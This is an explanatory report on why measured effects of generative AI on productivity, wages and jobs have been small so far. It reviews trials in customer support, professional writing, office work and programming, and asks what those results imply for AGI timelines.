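# Small measured effects of generative AI on productivity and jobs as evidence about AGI timelines

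## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Generative AI produces text, code or images on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have since looked for its effects by running controlled trials that give only some workers access, by surveying firms, and by searching tax records, payrolls and national accounts for changes in pay, employment and output. Outside the controlled trials, most of the effects they have found are small. Forecasters disagree about what these small effects imply about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do for pay.

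The disagreement is sharper in 2026 because the models have become much more capable. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day using several proof-checkers.

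AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google (2026) said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results.

The national statistics look very different. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found "small and somewhat mixed" effects on the labor market and small effects so far on aggregate productivity. But they cite the Navier-Stokes result as a sign that AI is already speeding up research, and they think most of the transition probably lies ahead. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) had noted that financial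 markets respond strongly to news about AI, while data on output and employment show limited signs of broad change.

### AGI and timelines

The definition of AGI above concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. By this definition, AGI could exist for some time before it changed the economy much.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is weaker than "essentially all", but the charter's definition is stricter in another respect because it is not limited to cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much more exact definition, written so that people could forecast it. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90%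 of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. "Short" here means within about five years and "long" means well over a decade. A careful timeline spreads probability over many years. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a median of 2047. These are long timelines, and the panel gave them before the autumn's results in mathematics.

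### Productivity, exposure and adoption

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If an insurer's staff process 5,000 claims in 1,000 hours, their labor productivity is five claims an hour. If they process 5,500 claims in the same number of hours after the insurer buys new computers, their productivity has risen by 10%.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, where capital means equipment, buildings and software. Economists usually calculate its growth as what remains after subtracting the contributions of the inputs:

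TFP growth = output growth − (labor's share of costs × growth in hours) − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital)

Suppose the insurer's capital grew by 30% and capital makes up a third of its costs. Hours did not change, so the calculation is 10% − 0 − (1/3 × 30%), which is zero. The staff produce more per hour because they have more equipment, but the insurer as a whole is no more efficient than before.

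The distinction matters because the AI boom is partly an investment boom. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports by the research organization Epoch AI, puts US spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier. Spending on that scale can raise output and labor productivity even if nobody has found a better way to work. TFP is closer to what people mean when they ask if AI makes the economy more efficient, but it is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in measuring output, hours or capital.

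Exposure is a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses it. Translators have high exposure even at an agency that forbids AI. Adoption is actual use of AI by a worker or a firm. A study that compares more exposed with less exposed occupations therefore groups them by how much AI could matter, and it can mislead if workers in exposed jobs are slow to adopt AI.

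Adoption is hard to measure. The news site TechInformed summarized a Federal Reserve staff note that brought together three American surveys from late 2025 and after. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 10 workers each and no AI, and the tenth has 910 workers, of whom 400 use AI. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it. The Fed staff also pointed to differences in question wording and to respondents who may give the answer that sounds better.

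A count of users also doesn't measure how much they use the tools. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as a programmer who has AI agents running all day. Two indexes of actual use in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) suggest that adoption is widespread but shallow. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues describe it the same way in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), based on a survey of American executives.

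### Two ways to isolate the effect of AI

People who use AI differ from people who do not. They may be younger, keener or already better at their jobs, so simply comparing the two groups mixes up the effect of the tool with the qualities of its users. Researchers have two main ways to deal with this problem.

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who gets access to a tool. Suppose a company has 200 customer support agents and draws lots to give 100 of them an AI assistant. After a month, the agents with the assistant resolve 11 inquiries an hour and the others resolve 10. Because the draw was random, the two groups should have been alike on average at the start, so the researchers can credit the extra 10% to the assistant. If the company had asked for volunteers instead, it might have attracted agents who already resolved 11 an hour. Luck can still produce a gap in a randomized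 trial, especially a small one, so researchers report a range of uncertainty around the estimate.

The lottery decides which agents get access to the assistant, but some of them may never open it. If only half do, an average gain of one inquiry across everyone with access implies an average gain of two among those who use it, provided that access alone changes nothing for the rest. A trial also leaves most of the surrounding business unchanged, so it measures how fast agents work with the assistant this month but provides little evidence about whether the company will employ fewer of them in three years.

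Nobody can draw lots for a whole economy. For that, researchers often use a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how the gap between adopters and non-adopters changed after AI arrived. Take two groups of workers and their average monthly pay:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopters | $4,000 | $4,200 | +$200 |
| Non-adopters | $3,600 | $3,750 | +$150 |
| Gap | $400 | $450 | +$50 |

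The adopters earn $450 more at the end, but they already earned $400 more before the technology arrived. Their pay rose by $200, and $150 of that looks like the general rise in wages that everyone received, so the estimate of AI's effect is the remaining $50.

The method assumes that the gap would have stayed at $400 without AI, which no one can check directly. Researchers look at earlier years to see whether the assumption is plausible. If the gap was already widening by $50 a year before ChatGPT existed, the widening can't be attributed to the tool. The method also misses effects that hit both groups equally, which matters a good deal for economy-wide questions. If AI lowered pay by $30 for adopters and non-adopters alike, perhaps because employers everywhere needed fewer people, the gap would not change and the method would give an estimate of zero. A small result is therefore stronger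 evidence about the difference between the two groups than about what has happened to both of them together.

### From capability to wages and jobs

Several steps separate a model that can do a task from a change in anyone's pay. For a lawyer who reviews leases, the model must first be able to review one. She must then use it and finish faster, perhaps in 40 minutes instead of an hour. The saved time increases output only if she spends it on something of value, such as another lease, and only if clients have more leases for her to review. She may instead go home earlier, which benefits her but won't appear in her firm's accounts. If output rises, the gain may go to the partners as profit, to clients as lower fees or to the lawyer as higher pay, and the firm may hire fewer juniors.

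The chain therefore runs from capability to use, time saved, output, and finally wages and jobs. Different kinds of study measure different parts of it.

| Link | Where researchers observe it |
|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, and tests in which AI attempts complete paid projects |
| Use | Surveys of workers and firms, and logs kept by AI companies |
| Time saved | Randomized trials, and workers' own estimates in surveys |
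| Output | Trials that count finished work, company accounts, and industry and national statistics |
| Wages and jobs | Payroll records, and register data (government records of every worker's pay, hours and employer) |

Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, similarly divides the literature into "micro" evidence, from controlled studies and natural experiments on particular tasks or jobs, and "macro" evidence, from data on sectors, the labor market and the wider economy. The two kinds of evidence give very different impressions. The review in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) found that people in trials completed tasks in 15% to more than 50% less time, while labor-market indicators through 2024 and 2025 showed limited disruption. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with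 more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the recent national pickup.

These findings do not contradict each other. A trial can correctly record a 30% saving of time on a task while a study of tax records correctly finds no change in earnings, because they measure different links, and time saved on a task may not affect earnings. Rinehart (2026) centered his US Senate testimony on this gap, arguing that gains on tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages. He added that the workers AI could most easily replace are not the ones who benefit from its help.

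This shrinkage occurs even inside an AI company. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic suspects the real figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organization METR, estimated how much more research the eightfold figure implied. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and all the economic models he tried gave a multiple above two, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. A doubling of research output would be enormous by the standards of the wider economy, but it is still far below the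 eightfold increase in code.

### Three readings of small effects

One explanation for the small effects is that the models still cannot do important parts of most jobs, so people have to do them.

Another explanation is slow adoption. On this view, the models can already do far more than firms use them for, and large effects will follow once firms learn to use them and reorganize their work. The delay between a technology being able to do something and its wide, effective use is called the diffusion lag.

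Others expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI before it transforms other industries. If so, economic effects could remain small until shortly before AGI arrives. METR (2025) noted that experts disagree about whether automating AI research would speed up progress enough to transform the economy.

Slow adoption of generative AI is consistent with both short and long AGI timelines, though people easily mistake it for an argument about when AGI will come. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, holds that any lasting economic impact of the current language models would probably take years to show up in data on employment, output or productivity. Even so, laboratories might build AGI within five years, while most offices are still working out what to do with the models they bought in 2025, and the productivity statistics would look ordinary for almost all of that time.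 Someone who expects AGI to take decades can also accept the Brookings view but have separate reasons for the long timeline, such as a belief that progress in the models will slow down.

Both can agree on slow adoption because it concerns how quickly firms change, while a timeline is a forecast of how quickly AI gains abilities. Weak demand could still slow AI research, since AI companies fund some of it from sales. But if people with short and long timelines both thought small effects by 2026 were very likely, seeing those effects gives neither group much reason to change its forecast.

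## Trials in customer support, writing and office work

The best evidence that generative AI makes people faster comes from studies of workers doing a job with and without an AI tool. These studies cover the steps between AI capability and wages, in which workers save time and perhaps produce more. The studies of support agents, writers and office staff all tested tools in use between 2020 and early 2025, so none covers the models of 2026.

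### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of the agents work in the Philippines, and their customers are small businesses in the United States. Chats average about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong. The AI tool follows the chat and suggests replies, which the agent can send, edit or ignore. It ran on an early OpenAI GPT model, and most agents who got it did so in fall 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT.

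This was a staggered rollout and not a randomized trial. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before they could use the tool, only two people ran the sessions, and the company had a fixed budget for licenses. Managers decided who went when. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which in simplified form is:

issues resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × AI access

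AI access equals 1 in months when the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the tool.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the adjustments. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7, but the agents who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. The estimated gain is 24% without adjusting for differences between individual agents, and falls to 15%, or 0.3 extra issues an hour, after adjusting for those differences and for experience. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. On average, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

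The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify the control group, so they compared 22 agents who got the tool with agents who had not yet received it. The gains were similar to those in the full rollout, which is mildly reassuring, but this comparison was not randomized.

Gains varied widely around the 15% average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before they had the tool. With it, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the top fifth resolved no more than before and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Gains also fell with experience, from about 0.7 issues an hour for agents in their first month to none for those with more than a year in the job. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5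 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

In this study, the best agents resolved as many issues an hour with AI as without it, but the quality of their work fell slightly. People who doubt that AGI is near sometimes overstate this result, citing it as evidence that AI makes experienced workers less productive.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a similar tool, but with access assigned at random. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 support agents an assistant based on its own Qwen models. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and agents could send either with one click.

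Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster. But that step takes only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts almost eight minutes, and the whole chat became just 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer did not change, so an agent with a better diagnosis still had the same solutions available.

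The effect was small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using suggestions in every chat, rather than in none, would shorten chats by about 4%. That is still well below the 8.5% reduction at the software company, although Alibaba's trial took place three years later. Agents at the software company had long technical conversations, while those at Alibaba handled short chats about refunds and deliveries. AI did not get worse between 2020 and 2024, so the size of these effects is a poor measure of what AI can do. It depends at least as much on how much room the job leaves for help.

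At Alibaba, too, the weakest agents gained most. Ni and colleagues estimate that access to the assistant raised the ratings of the bottom fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Customers of the top agents also came back slightly more often with the same problem. Disruption is a more likely cause than irrelevant suggestions. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly. The suggestions they received matched the actual problem about as often as everyone else's, and they used fewer of them.

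Some of the apparent gain among low-rated agents and loss among high-rated agents may be regression to the mean. Agents with unusually bad ratings over four weeks tend to improve afterwards, because some of them were just unlucky, and agents with unusually good ratings tend to slip. Comparing low-rated agents with and without the assistant should correct for this. But the ratings of low-rated agents with access rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the estimated effect. This implies that the ratings of low-rated agents without access barely rose, which would be surprising if some of them had just been unlucky.

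### Professional writing

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found much larger time savings in an online experiment in early 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had a similar extra step. Experienced professionals graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them.

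The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time, finishing 11 minutes sooner than the others, who took 27 minutes, and the quality of its work rose by 18%. In that group, writers who had done badly on the first task got better grades on the second and finished sooner, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes. Grades on the first task also predicted grades on the second less well with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.14) than without it (0.41).

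For these tasks, the experiment was close to a direct test of the model, because most participants with access to ChatGPT did very little to its text. A third of them said they had submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but most of those were active for no more than two minutes after pasting it in. The editing didn't help, since people who used ChatGPT got no better grades than raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang had given to the graders.

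The tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well. A short prompt could describe each one completely, and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs. In a survey two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. At two months, 42% of the people who had been given ChatGPT in the experiment had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others.

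### Office work with Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts generative AI inside the programs that office workers already use for email, documents and video meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, which places the tool in the GPT-4 generation. About half of the workers got a license, and the firms kept to the random assignment for six months. Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, recorded activity in its own programs but not the content of anyone's work.

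Workers with a Copilot license spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from a baseline of 11.7. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email. Dillon and colleagues call this concentration time, although the measure only shows that the workers were not in their inbox.

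Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. The number of documents that workers completed did not change detectably, and there was no clear gain in how fast they completed them overall. Documents with more than one contributor took about 25% less time among regular users. However, the estimates for documents are imprecise because fewer than half of the workers used the word processor regularly.

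Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed what they could change alone. A worker can handle her email differently on her own, but she can't shorten a meeting or take over more reports without her colleagues' agreement. Each firm could buy only 300 licenses, and only about 12% of the median worker's close coworkers had one. Workers with more licensed colleagues did not behave very differently, but even on their teams, an average of only 37% of coworkers had access. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if a whole company had the tool and reorganized around it.

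Use also varied between firms. Workers with a license used Copilot in 6% of weeks in the lowest-use firm and 75% in the highest. A worker's firm explained about twice as much of the variation in use as her previous habits with email, meetings and documents. Differences in training or management may account for this, but Dillon and colleagues could not observe either. The participants may not have been typical of their firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, says most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of it because participants had only an even chance of getting a license.

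The time saved on email averages about 3% of a 40-hour week across everyone with a license. Nobody measured what the workers did with that time, so the trial can't show whether their output rose. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no measurable change in the earnings or hours of Danish chatbot users.

### Minutes saved in the British civil service

The British government ran a larger trial of Copilot, but with weaker measurements, giving licenses to 20,000 civil servants in a dozen organizations in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which the agency says would amount to 13 working days a year.

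That figure comes from a survey question. Participants chose a band, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and the agency counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, except the top band, which it counted as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 people responded, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas usage records show that about 20% of license holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who did not respond saved nothing, the average would drop to about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the estimate depends heavily on how much time those people saved.

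The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who did not. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an estimated time saving of 19 minutes a day. The comparison group provides better evidence than a survey of users alone would, but the estimate still relies on what staff said about their own efficiency.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) was the smallest of these evaluations but checked the claimed savings most thoroughly. It covered 1,000 licenses, about 70% of which went to volunteers. For a week, staff recorded in a diary how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they threw the output away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. Even so, most kinds of task showed small savings, with the largest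 in writing. Scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot.

The department found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licenses had not noticed any improvement. Computing reported this under the headline *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. But the department did not measure output across the pilot in a way that could have revealed an increase. It interviewed six colleagues without licenses, and watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five without it. It could easily have missed a 3% or 5% increase in output. The pilot is good evidence that time savings recorded in a diary do not automatically lead to visible results, but very weak evidence that output stayed the same.

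### What a trial of an assistant can measure

In all of these studies, a person stayed in charge. The support tools could not send messages to customers, and Copilot's users decided what to do with its drafts. The results therefore measure how much AI helps workers, but this report defines AGI by what AI could do in their place. Even a perfect model would have had limited effects at Alibaba, because support agents still had to read its suggestions, wait for customers and follow the company's rules. Only Noy and Zhang measured the model's work separately, by having graders mark its unedited text.

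The studies also leave out most of what an employer might do next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. The company might cut staff by that much, or it might hire more people because customers ask for help more often once help is quick. The data include neither wages nor overall hiring, so they can't show which happened. A later section covers the separate calculation of how a saving on one task adds up to output for a firm or a country.

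A trial that ended in 2024 also can't establish the effect of a 2026 model. A better model might give larger gains on the same tasks. It might also do whole tasks that earlier models couldn't attempt, which a study of suggested replies can't estimate. So neither a 40% saving on press releases nor a 1% saving on refund chats indicates how close AGI is.

### Why novices gain most

Both support studies found the largest gains among the weakest workers, and Noy and Zhang found the same for writing quality. This may be because AI passes on what good workers already know and cannot go beyond it. If that were true of AI in general, the lack of gains for experts would suggest a ceiling on what AI can do, which would be a reason to expect AGI later.

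There is good evidence that the tool at the software company passed on known practice. Its developer trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. Once agents had the tool, the weaker ones changed their wording more than the stronger ones, and the two groups began to write more alike. Agents also seem to have retained some of the practice. When the tool failed, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Failures were rare, so this estimate is rough.

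But a tool that imitates the best agents will help them little, even if its underlying model could do more with different training. The gains also depended on each agent's experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that chats about the most common problems became about 10% shorter, while those about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter. Among problems that were equally common overall, agents saved the most time on the kinds they had personally handled least often, and top agents have fewer of these gaps in their experience.

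Novices can gain the most even when the model is better than every expert. Suppose a weak writer would get a grade of 3 alone and a strong writer a 5, and both submit whatever the model writes. If the model's work earns a 5, the weak writer gains two points and the strong writer none. If it earns a 7, the weak writer gains four points and the strong writer two. The weak writer gains two points more in both cases, so the difference between their gains doesn't show whether the model is better than the strong writer.

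If experts gained nothing because the model had nothing to add, that would be evidence of a ceiling. The trials provide less of this evidence than they first appear to. Noy and Zhang's strong writers got no better grades with AI, but they saved as much time as the weak ones. At Alibaba, interruptions seem to have hurt the top agents, and a different screen layout might fix that. The top agents at the software company come closest to showing a ceiling, but they were using a model from 2020 that had learned from people like them.

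Writing chat replies and press releases is also unlikely to reveal abilities beyond those of experts, because a good worker could usually have given the best available answer. Mathematics is a better test. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which independent mathematicians confirmed in November 2026, settled a question that no expert had been able to answer. An AI assistant in a call center may still only pass on known practice, but this is no longer true of AI in general.

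## Trials with programmers

Randomized trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI tools help programmers. In trials from 2022 and 2023, programmers who used AI completed about a quarter more work. In an early 2025 trial with better models, AI made programmers slower. Since then, programmers have moved from tools that suggest a few lines of code to agents that can write and test code on their own. Many now refuse to work without AI, which makes a new trial hard to run.

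### GitHub Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed, like autocomplete. Microsoft and Accenture gave it to a randomly chosen group and made the others wait for months. At the manufacturer, everyone got access within about six weeks, and only the order in which teams got it was random.

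The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review before the changes become part of the product.

| Company | Developers | Start | Change in weekly pull requests among Copilot users | Standard error |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 320 | July 2023 | +18% | 19 points |
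| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September 2023 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined, after exclusions | 4,867 | | +26% | 10 points |

The combined estimate has a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, so Copilot probably helped, but the gain could be modest or very large. Microsoft's estimate is the most precise of the three and has almost two-thirds of the weight in the average.

The estimate is imprecise even with nearly 5,000 developers, partly because a developer's output varies a lot from week to week. The average Microsoft developer completed no pull requests in more than half of weeks. Many also ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access completed about 4% more pull requests than those without, a difference that could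 easily be due to chance. The 27% in the table is much larger because it estimates the effect on people who used Copilot, and it gives more weight to periods when the two groups differed most in their use.

Accenture had started another trial but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

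Newer and more junior developers seemed to gain the most. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among developers who had joined more recently and by 13% among those who had been there longer. They rose by 40% among junior developers and by 7% among senior ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the customer support studies provide stronger evidence that AI helps novices most.

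### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR tested newer tools on 16 developers who knew their code very well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

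Each developer first listed real work their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split anything that would take more than two hours into smaller tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on the task. This order matters because developers who already knew they could use AI might have divided the work differently or chosen easier tasks.

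The developers completed 246 tasks. On 136 of them, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110, they had to work without generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

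log(time taken) = a + b × AI allowed + c × log(forecast time without AI)

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, and the forecast adjusts for how hard the task was. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. They took 34% longer on a simple comparison of averages, but 19% longer after the adjustment, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five:

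- The developers already knew the code, and AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers said AI sometimes made unwanted changes in other parts of the code.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.
- The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output when they could use it.
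- The developers were too optimistic about AI. They were free to stop using it, so a developer who noticed that it was costing time could have avoided most of the loss.

The evidence for each explanation is tentative because it comes from small subsets of an already small trial.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against the common objection that the developers did not know how to use the tools. The developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, but this could be due to chance, and those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

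The trial shows that AI in early 2025 could do well on programming tests and still fail to help an expert with familiar code. It is much weaker evidence about beginners, new projects or later models. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on its own but typically left out documentation or important tests, which one would expect a better model to add.

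### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 both with and without AI. They could tell which tasks would take longer, but not how AI would change the time they took. This is a serious problem for any study that asks workers how much time they save, including the British trial in which civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day.

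Workers now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects, reported the smallest increases in value. They may have been more accurate or may have overcorrected. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so keen users of AI are probably overrepresented.

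Gains in speed and value can differ even if everyone answers accurately, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026) separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose a programmer used to fix four bugs in an eight-hour day. With AI, she fixes four in six hours and spends the other two on a dashboard that would have taken her 16 hours by hand. She is 1.3 times as fast on her old tasks. She is three times as fast on her new mix of tasks, which would have taken 24 hours without AI. If the dashboard is worth as much as two bug fixes, the value of her day's work has risen by only 50%.

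AI can save people a lot of time on the tasks they give it without a similar gain overall. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its staff were 1.5 to 13 times as fast on work they did with the coding agent Claude Code in January. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

### The second METR trial

METR started a new trial with better tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported the results in February, from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Allowing AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more) for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% (interval from 15% less to 9% more) for the 47 new recruits.

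METR gives these figures as a "speedup of -18%" and "-4%", which are easy to misread because the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the estimate for the original developers hardly changed, but the estimate went from 19% more time to 18% less.

Both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because more developers than before refused to take part, not wanting to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, in case the coin toss meant doing them without AI.

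This probably makes the measured gain too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two. Across all ten, it cuts her time from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she withholds from the trial the two tasks on which AI helps most, it will find a saving of only 10%, even if the researchers randomize the remaining tasks properly.

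METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks it likely that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but the developers may include the heaviest users of AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate what the trial missed. The time saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer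 who seemed to gain most. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and their savings were similar to these two higher figures, the overall saving would be about 20%. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.

### Coding agents in 2026

The best evidence on newer agents comes from large studies without random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that can edit files and run commands. It used data on engineers who never used either agent to predict how many pull requests colleagues who used one in the first full week of January would have completed without it. Those colleagues actually completed 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed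 no clear sign of fading over almost four months.

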